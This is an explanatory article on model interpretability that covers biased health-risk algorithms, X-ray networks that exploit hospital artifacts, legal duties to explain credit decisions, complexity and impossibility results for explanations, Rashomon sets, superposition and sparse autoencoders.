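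Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the program automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among qualifying patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

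The bias arose because the developer wanted to find patients with complex health needs but trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs. It predicted costs fairly well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they face more obstacles to getting care. An accurate forecast of costs therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

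To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way to predict different targets. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the total-cost model.

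Doctors made the final decision about who joined the program, and they saw further information about patients above a certain score, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

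The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Keeping the inputs and training process the same but changing the target to a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The article does not specify whether the algorithm was a neural network, but the finding does not depend on that. A short scorecard for predicting costs would have had the same bias, even though every line of it might have looked sensible. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the algorithm's outputs with the patients' health, and could explain it because they knew what the developer had trained the algorithm to predict. Such a check may not need much data. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit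 and Explicit Racial Biases* used the same case to test a method for choosing the least biased target, and found that 1,024 patient records were enough.

COMPAS may have a similar flaw, because it predicts arrests rather than crimes. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that recorded crime partly reflects how closely the police watch a group. A score could therefore predict arrests equally well for Black and white defendants and still exaggerate the difference in how much crime they commit.

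### X-ray networks that recognize the hospital

Unlike COMPAS and the health algorithm, whose inputs had names, an image network works from pixels, which can carry information that nobody meant to supply. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested the networks on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. The three collections together held 158,323 images.

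A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 overstated how well the network did at either hospital, since its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone.

The pooled figure could exceed both because 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. At these rates, in nearly three-quarters of the pairs that AUC compares, the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A network can rank those pairs correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

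A separate network trained to recognize the hospital correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heatmaps of its activations highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

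This shows that a network can detect the hospital, but not that the pneumonia networks used that information. To find out, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. Only the division of cases had changed, so this result is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a clue.

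The same thing could happen inside one hospital. A network could distinguish portable X-rays from Mount Sinai's wards from those from its emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colors inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

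The Indiana results are less precise than the others because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. The AUC of 0.815 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on images from a single hospital also did about as well in Indiana as at their original hospital. But similar failures appeared during the pandemic, according to *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed at new hospitals.

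Here the systems were neural networks, and their complexity was part of the problem. A network with seven million parameters can detect from the pixels which hospital an image came from without anyone noticing, whereas a scorecard can use the hospital only if somebody adds a visible line for it. Yet Zech and colleagues exposed the fault mainly by auditing, which involved testing the outputs at other hospitals and altering the training data. Their heatmaps came from the network that identified hospitals, so they could not show how much a pneumonia prediction depended on the token.

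However, testing a network at other hospitals may not reveal that it has learned the wrong feature. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It would do well at every hospital that treats patients this way but miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), writing about astronomy in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that scientists can rely on an opaque method when other methods provide independent checks on its results. For the collapsed lung, a suitable check would be to test the network on patients who have not yet received a tube.

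### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons, and these must describe factors it actually considered. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. In effect, the rule requires lenders that use black-box models to give faithful explanations of their decisions, not merely plausible ones.

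The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded in a 2022 circular that this rule bars a lender from using a complex algorithm if the lender then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. The circular was only guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew the circular.

Logistic regression, which FICO uses partly for its readability, makes this duty easy to meet. According to Lipton, FICO sorts inputs such as the debt ratio and the average age of accounts into bands. Each band adds a fixed amount to the sum, so a lender can list the inputs that hurt an applicant's score the most. A GAM also allows a list like this. Caruana and colleagues built a GAM to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it gave one patient a 93% probability of returning. The largest contributions came from 40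 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. A neural network does not provide such a list. A lender can change one input and run the network again, but the effect may depend on the values of all the other inputs.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. Lipton asked in 2016 how anyone could prove that such an explanation was correct and not merely soothing. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified part of this duty in a case where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. If a company considers some of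 this information a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the customer's right to the information against the company's interest in secrecy.

Handing over a complex formula does not satisfy the ruling, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can do that without understanding its model. For instance, the company could run a neural network again with a higher income and report whether the applicant would have passed.

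The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The organization that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

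None of these rules bans black boxes outright. The American credit rule comes closest, because a lender that cannot find out why its model rejected an applicant cannot give the reasons the law requires. But an accurate explanation to one person can still miss the kind of fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found. A Black patient whom the health algorithm passed over could have been told, truthfully, that their expected costs were low. Only a comparison across thousands of patients showed that white patients with the same score were healthier.

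## What mathematics says about explanation and accuracy

A company can find out how one change would have affected an application by running its model again. The applicant may want to know the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, which can be much harder to find. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 17 trillion ways to change ten of them. Some kinds of model allow a shortcut, but probably no shortcut always works for neural networks. Mathematics also shows when using only simple, readable models should increase prediction error and when it should not.

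### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare kinds of model by how much computation it takes to explain their decisions. The models have yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. The questions studied include whether changing at most k inputs can reverse a decision, and whether the decision has a "sufficient reason" of at most k inputs, which is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are.

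Both questions are easy for a linear model. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least five points, and four items are worth 3, 2, 2 and 1. An applicant with all four has eight points. Removing the 3-point item leaves five, which is still enough, but also removing a 2-point item leaves only three. The smallest change that leads to rejection is therefore two items. These two items add up to five, so they are also a smallest sufficient reason for the approval. Taking the items in order of size works even with thousands of inputs, because the value of each item doesn't depend on the others.

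In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others. The unit h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) in the counting network computes "and" for two inputs, and max(0, 1 − x) computes "not". Networks built from such units can encode any logical formula, so answering questions about a network can be as hard as solving the hardest logic puzzles.

The table gives the results. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches may rejoin.

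| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| With these inputs fixed, how many cases get a "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

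A problem is in P if it can be solved in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed answer is quick to check, and for a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that solves either kind quickly in every case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. For example, confirming that a proposed set of inputs is a sufficient reason for a network's decision requires ruling out every combination of the other inputs that would reverse it. #P-complete problems involve counting the solutions, not just determining whether one exists. The gaps between these classes depend on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

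The table mostly supports the common view that networks are harder to explain, but it also shows that simple models can be hard to explain. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. The path through the tree always gives a sufficient reason, but there may be a shorter one. For example, if a tree tests income and then debt, and approves everyone with low debt on both branches, the path includes income even though low debt alone is enough for approval.

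Counting is as hard for linear models as for networks when the weights can have many digits. For linear models, exact counting is fast if the weights are small whole numbers, as on a scorecard, and approximate counting is fast whatever the weights. Under standard assumptions, neither is fast for networks.

Using a finer measure and a further unproved assumption, Barceló and colleagues also showed that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The classes in the table do not show this effect of depth because the network problems are already hard with only a few layers.

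These results measure how hard it is for a computer to produce an explanation, so a linear model with 50,000 inputs counts as easy to explain even though no person could simulate it. They also allow any combination of inputs, including ones that never occur, such as a pregnant man. Excluding unrealistic combinations can make explanation harder. *Hard to Explain* (2024) finds that when a neural network is used to identify realistic inputs, explaining even a tree or a linear model becomes as complex as explaining the network. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends the analysis to combinations of models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends it to models such as GAMs.

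### Finding the part of a network that does the work

A sufficient reason is a set of inputs. Researchers who look inside a network instead want to find a circuit, a set of units that carries out one behavior. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard circuits are to find. In one version of the problem, the circuit must give the same output as the whole network after every other unit is deleted.

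Finding a circuit within a neural network that has at most a given number of units and matches the network on one input is NP-complete. A circuit that matches the network on test examples may still fail on others, but finding a small circuit that matches on every possible input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder. Finding small circuits remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size.

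Some weaker goals are easy to achieve. Finding units that respond strongly to one set of examples and weakly to another takes little more than running the network on both sets. Finding a circuit with at least one essential unit is also easy, and can be done by deleting units from the whole network one by one until the output changes. The last unit deleted was essential to the circuit it was removed from, but many of that circuit's other units may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes parts that seem to make little difference, succeeds at this easier task but not at finding a smallest circuit.

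These are all worst-case results. Assuming P ≠ NP, they rule out a fast method that works on every network, but a hospital's network may be much easier to analyze than the worst one. Programs for solving logical formulas often work well in practice even though their problem is NP-complete, and researchers could translate the one-input circuit problem into a form these programs accept. Training might also give networks a structure that makes the problem easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that do not match the network's behavior. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for circuits with provable guarantees.

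### One network, several explanations

Even unlimited computing power would not always single out one explanation. The two networks for "exactly one of x1 and x2" show why. One counts the inputs that are on and cancels the count when both are, while the other detects "x1 without x2" and "x2 without x1". A single network could combine them by averaging their two outputs and answering "yes" if the average is at least 0.25.

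If a researcher deletes the two counting units, the average is 0.5 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so every answer is still right. The same happens if the researcher deletes the other two units. Each pair is a smallest sufficient circuit, yet the pairs share no hidden units and work in different ways. A full description of the network would include both, but a search that stops at the first small circuit would find only one. Adolfi and colleagues proved that counting a network's sufficient circuits is #P-complete, so counting the alternatives may be impractical.

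A single circuit can also be interpreted in two ways. A unit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 means yes. If 0 means yes, the same unit computes "or", because its output is yes whenever at least one input is. The data determine what the network's inputs and outputs mean, but nothing determines which value means yes in its hidden layers. Both interpretations predict every activation correctly, so a researcher needs another reason to prefer one, such as how simply it describes the rest of the network.

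### What attribution scores can establish

Many post-hoc methods score each input for its contribution to one output, without searching for circuits. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common, both compare the output with a baseline, such as the average output over the training data or the output for a blank image.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that, like SHAP and Integrated Gradients, satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

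When a model has only one input, completeness alone determines the score. Take two invented models that give a loan applicant points for income x, with a baseline income of 0:

- Model A gives x points.
- Model B gives 3x points up to an income of 1, and 4 − x above that.

Models A and B both give 0 points at the baseline and 2 points at an income of 2, so income gets a score of 2 in each. But a small raise would help this applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. A network with two ReLU units can compute model B as 3·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1).

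Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any two patterns of behavior near the applicant, as long as the class of models is rich enough, which ordinary neural networks are. Someone can always adjust the model far from the applicant until the scores match. Let sensitivity and specificity be the worst-case chances that a test based on the score correctly recognizes each of the two patterns. The theorem states that

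specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than guessing without looking at the score. A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that raising the input raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the input has no effect.

Like the results on circuits, this leaves open whether trained networks are easier to explain than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets, computed the scores for 20 test examples, and compared them with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether to raise or lower an input and at detecting whether the network was sensitive to it. Simpler methods based only on small changes to the input sometimes did better on tabular data. On images, where each score was for a single pixel, every method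 was about as good as guessing.

The scores may still be useful for their original purpose, explaining how an output differs from a baseline. To learn what would happen if an input changed, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing it and running the model many times. Zech and colleagues took a similar approach, altering the training data to see whether their X-ray networks relied on which hospital an image came from.

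Explanations that treat each input separately can also miss how inputs work together. A partial dependence curve shows a model's average output for each value of one input, with the other inputs left as they are in the data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) proves that if the inputs are independent, the sum of these curves, shifted by a constant, is the best possible summary of the model that treats each input separately. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is on, and 0 otherwise. If each input is independently on half the time, both curves are flat at 0.5. The best such summary is then 0.5 for every input, which doesn't show how the model works. The theorem doesn't hold when inputs depend on one another, and on real data of that kind SHAP gave better summaries than the curves. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate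 impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and shows that scoring whole groups of inputs can avoid the problem.

### What restricting the model does to its error

If explanations of a black box are hard to find and easy to misread, a developer might prefer to train a readable model from the start. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyze what this does to accuracy without having to define interpretability. Let H be the set of all models the developer would consider, and let H_I be the subset that people judge to be interpretable. Let R(h) be the chance that model h misclassifies a new case, and let R\*(H) be the lowest such chance for any model in H. Every model in H_I is also in H, so

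R\*(H_I) ≥ R\*(H).

The best interpretable model can never beat the best model overall. But developers do not get to use the best model, because they have to choose one from limited data. If training picks the model ĥ from H, its error has two parts:

R(ĥ) = R\*(H) + [R(ĥ) − R\*(H)].

The first part is the approximation error. The second, the estimation error, is the cost of learning from a finite sample, and we can write it as E(H). If training on H_I picks ĥ_I, the effect of the restriction is

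R(ĥ_I) − R(ĥ) = [R\*(H_I) − R\*(H)] − [E(H) − E(H_I)].

The first bracket is never negative. The second is often positive, because a smaller set of models gives training fewer chances to fit accidents of the sample. The restriction improves accuracy whenever the second bracket is larger. These invented figures show how the answer can depend on the amount of data:

| | Best possible error | Total error after training on 500 patients | Total error after training on 500,000 patients |
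|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 10% | 10% + 6% = 16% | 10% + 0.2% = 10.2% |
| Scorecard | 12% | 12% + 1% = 13% | 12% + 0.03% = 12.03% |

The scorecard is the more accurate model with 500 patients but not with 500,000. The estimation errors in the table are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, as in a standard bound from learning theory. That bound also grows with the flexibility of the set of models, but it covers the worst model in the set, and a trained network may have a far smaller error. Having billions of weights is therefore not enough to show that a network has a large estimation error.

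A good interpretable model may also exist but be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three parts joined by "or", such as "(A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)". Under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP, no fast method is guaranteed to find an accurate rule of this form, even if one fits the data perfectly. Learning becomes fast if the developer accepts an equivalent rule made of many short statements joined by "and". But with 20 inputs there are up to 64,000 candidate statements, so the resulting rule may be too long to read.

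### Noise and the Rashomon set

The decomposition shows that the result can go either way, but not which way it will go on a given problem. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. The Rashomon set makes this precise. For a set of models F and a small margin θ, it is

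{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ},

where L is the error on the training data and f̂ is the model with the lowest such error. With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to the set.

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. The Rashomon set is the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Suppose that a fraction r of all models is in this set, and that simple models are scattered at random among all models. Then the chance that none of k simple models is in the set is at most (1 − r)^k. If r is 1%, 459 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that at least one is in the set. If r is one in a million, it takes about 4.6 million.

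Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample. They also give conditions under which a large set contains a simple model. The main condition is that every complex model has a simple one close to it.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why Rashomon sets are often large for data about people. Many outcomes in such data are noisy. Whether someone commits a crime within two years, for example, depends partly on chance events such as getting a job.

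A short calculation shows how noise can bring a simple model into the set. Suppose the best network misclassifies 2% of patients and a scorecard misclassifies 8%. Now reverse each patient's outcome with probability ρ. A model is wrong if it was right and the outcome changed, or if it was wrong and the outcome stayed the same. An error of L therefore becomes

ρ(1 − L) + (1 − ρ)L = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L.

With ρ = 0.35, the network's error is 35.6% and the scorecard's is 37.4%. The gap has fallen from 6 points to 1.8, so with a margin of 2 points the scorecard is now in the Rashomon set. The gap is also harder to detect. In a test on 300 patients, each measured error rate would typically be off by nearly 3 points, so the scorecard could show the lower error by chance.

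The practical effect depends on where the noise comes from. If chance events changed the patients' outcomes, the hospital loses only 1.8 points by using the scorecard. But if clerks recorded the outcomes wrongly, the scorecard still gets 8% of patients' true outcomes wrong and the network 2%, and the noisy records only make the difference look smaller. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy, and expect both kinds of noise to contribute.

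Their own argument is that noise leads developers to choose simpler models. Noise increases the variance of a model's errors, which widens the gap between its results on training data and on held-back data. A developer who notices the gap switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. In that class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best one, so an even simpler model may do just as well. In the researchers' tests on 19 datasets, this share fell as the models became more complex. When they added noise to 12 datasets, the number of good decision trees rose on average.

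A large ratio alone proves little, because the Rashomon set compares models only with the best in their own class. A class containing only the model "predict no stroke for everyone" has a ratio of 100%. The argument therefore depends on the developer checking that the simpler class does at least as well on held-back data. Semenova and colleagues also say that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

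### Why the argument may not extend to images and language

Rudin, a coauthor of both papers, told Scallan that many high-stakes datasets, such as those on loans, criminal risk and health care, are too noisy to support complex models (*On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, 2026). The experiments in the two papers likewise used mostly tabular data and simple model classes such as trees and linear models.

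Labels for photographs are often much cleaner, since people usually agree on whether a picture shows a cat. Semenova and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much good models can differ. If the best model has a training error of L, the average share of cases on which two good models disagree is at most

2(L + θ)(1 − L − θ) + 2θ.

With θ = 0.01, this is 6% when the best model has an error of 1%, and 45% when it has an error of 30%. On clean data, good models must therefore make nearly the same predictions, which leaves less room for a simple alternative. One can still exist. For example, "exactly one of x1 and x2" has no noise, and a small tree computes it perfectly.

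*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that the trade-off disappears if the data are noisy enough and simple models can also approximate the complex ones well. Language meets the first condition, because the next word in a text is often very uncertain, but it does not seem to meet the second. Simple models that count short sequences of words predict the next word much worse than large networks do, and developers have so much text that the simple models' lower estimation error gives them little advantage. Images pose a similar problem, at least for models that add up a score for each pixel. If a cat moves to the other side of a photograph, different pixels show it, so a model with a fixed score for each pixel cannot recognize it in both places.

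## What single neurons represent

For images and language, where short models do badly, understanding a prediction requires looking inside the network. Single neurons are the natural place to start because each one outputs just one number. If every neuron stood for one thing that people can name, such as a wheel or a past-tense verb, people could follow the network's computation in those terms. Researchers found some neurons like this early on, but they also found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. By 2023 much of the field had given up on interpreting neurons one at a time. In 2026 several teams argued that this was a mistake.

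### Neurons that seem to mix concepts

A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that the same network's signal for "car" also seemed to spread into a group of dog-detecting neurons.

Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what activates each neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. A language model then used the explanation to guess the neuron's activation on each word of some text. Each explanation's score measured how closely the guesses matched the real activations. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*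 (2026), the guesses had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the real activations for just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%. Cammarata, who started the project, later put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the team's most generous measure. Some neurons may have scored low because their explanations were poor, since GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to websites. One of the researchers rated how easy a sample of neurons was to interpret, on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it.

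Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to each neuron's maximum activation into 11 equal bands and showed the rater examples drawn evenly from them, rather than only the examples that activated the neuron most. They did this because many neurons appear to have one meaning until someone looks at their weaker activations. Much of the later disagreement is about whether those weaker activations matter.

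In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched seven language models for neurons that represent any of more than 100 properties of text, such as whether a passage is Python code. They trained simple classifiers to detect each property using only a few neurons, or just one. In the middle layers, single neurons often seemed dedicated to one property. In the early layers, the models represented phrases such as "social security" with combinations of neurons, each of which also fired for many unrelated phrases.

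### Superposition

The leading explanation for such combinations was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A direction is a pattern of activations across several neurons. With two neurons, we can plot each neuron's activation on its own axis of a graph, and each direction is an arrow from the origin.

Suppose a network has to store three concepts, A, B and C, in two neurons. It can use three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To store an input, the network multiplies each arrow by the strength of its concept and adds the results. To read a concept back, it multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that concept's arrow and adds the products. An arrow gives 1 when multiplied by itself in this way and −0.5 when multiplied by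 either of the others, so

reading for A = strength of A − 0.5 × (strength of B + strength of C).

A ReLU then replaces any negative reading with zero.

| What is active | Two neurons' activations | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B at 1 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.5 | 0.75, 0.43 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
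| A, B and C at 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is active, the ReLU removes all the interference. When two are active at full strength, each reads as half its true value. A weaker concept can read as zero, as B does in the third row.

Whether superposition is a good trade depends on how often concepts occur together. If three concepts are each active in 1% of inputs, independently of one another, then two or more are active in about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them. If each is active in half of inputs, this rises to 57%. Superposition therefore suits rare concepts, and most things text can be about are rare. In an earlier toy experiment, Anthropic researchers showed that superposition can arise spontaneously during training when concepts are rare. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one of their small networks, which had 30 neurons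 for 400 concepts.

Both neurons in the example are polysemantic. The first reacts to all three concepts, and the second is positive for B and negative for C. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and that superposition is only one possible cause of it.

Bricken and colleagues give a simple example of a neuron that mixes contexts without overlapping directions. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, which leaves no room for directions to overlap. It sees four equally common contexts, each followed by its own word. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model predicts that word with certainty but has to divide its guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in the first two contexts, the model always has to choose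 between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that mixes two contexts. When the researchers trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the neurons were still hard to interpret.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, researchers can look for the directions instead of reading the neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active items from a long list of features. Let x be the list of activations in a layer. For each feature i, the autoencoder computes a strength

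f_i = max(0, w_i·(x − b) + c_i)

and then tries to rebuild the activations as

x̂ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …,

where d_i is the direction of feature i, an arrow of length 1. The other letters stand for weights and biases that the autoencoder learns. Training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + …).

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstructed activations. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is smaller when fewer features are active. The researcher sets the penalty's weight, λ.

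The three-concept example shows why the penalty is necessary. The activations (1, 0) could mean that A has strength 1, or that A has strength 2 and B and C each have strength 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the penalty favors the first.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations from their one-layer model and closely examined one with 4,096 features. The rater who gave the median neuron a score of 0 gave the median band of feature activations a 12. One feature responded to Hebrew text, though no neuron in the model had Hebrew among the examples that activated it most strongly. Another responded to DNA sequences, and switching it off made the model worse at predicting them. The following year, Anthropic researchers extracted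 roughly 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model, according to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026).

Which features an autoencoder finds depends on how many the researcher sets it to find. With 512 features, the autoencoder had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and with 4,096 it had three. One of the three responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third looked arbitrary until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary text. They conjecture that an ideal, much longer list of features exists and that shorter lists summarize it, but they cannot tell how many features it would have.

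### What the autoencoders missed

An autoencoder's copy of the activations is imperfect, and the errors are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues measured the effect of these errors by feeding the rebuilt activations back into the model. With 4,096 features, the rebuilt activations kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer provides.

Percentages like this can make a result look better than it is. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available into a language model usually made the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Raising the loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is a much bigger setback than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in training take the most computing power. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied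 that converting loss to computing power is hard to do well, but agreed that nobody knew how to evaluate autoencoders.

Practical results in 2025 were also disappointing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that methods trained on labeled examples often did better than autoencoders.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then wrote explanations for a sample of the autoencoders' features, and the researchers scored how well the explanations identified the words that activated each feature. In many settings, the scores for the random networks were similar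 to those for the trained ones, especially in the largest model.

A random network has learned nothing about language, but its input is still language, so it can have features that respond to one particular word. Such features are easy to describe, and the random networks had many of them. In the trained networks, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, but the standard scores did not measure this difference. Among the smaller models, random networks did score lower than trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model. The check therefore shows that a good description of when a feature is active is poor evidence that the network learned that feature or uses it, but it does not show that autoencoder features are meaningless.

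### A second look at InceptionV1

Early in 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons between neurons and autoencoders had measured neurons at the wrong point, after the layer's last weighted sum had mixed them together. When they used the activations from just before that sum, they needed about one-hundredth as many units to reproduce a behavior. With a better method for ranking neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce almost perfectly how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, and autoencoder features did no better.

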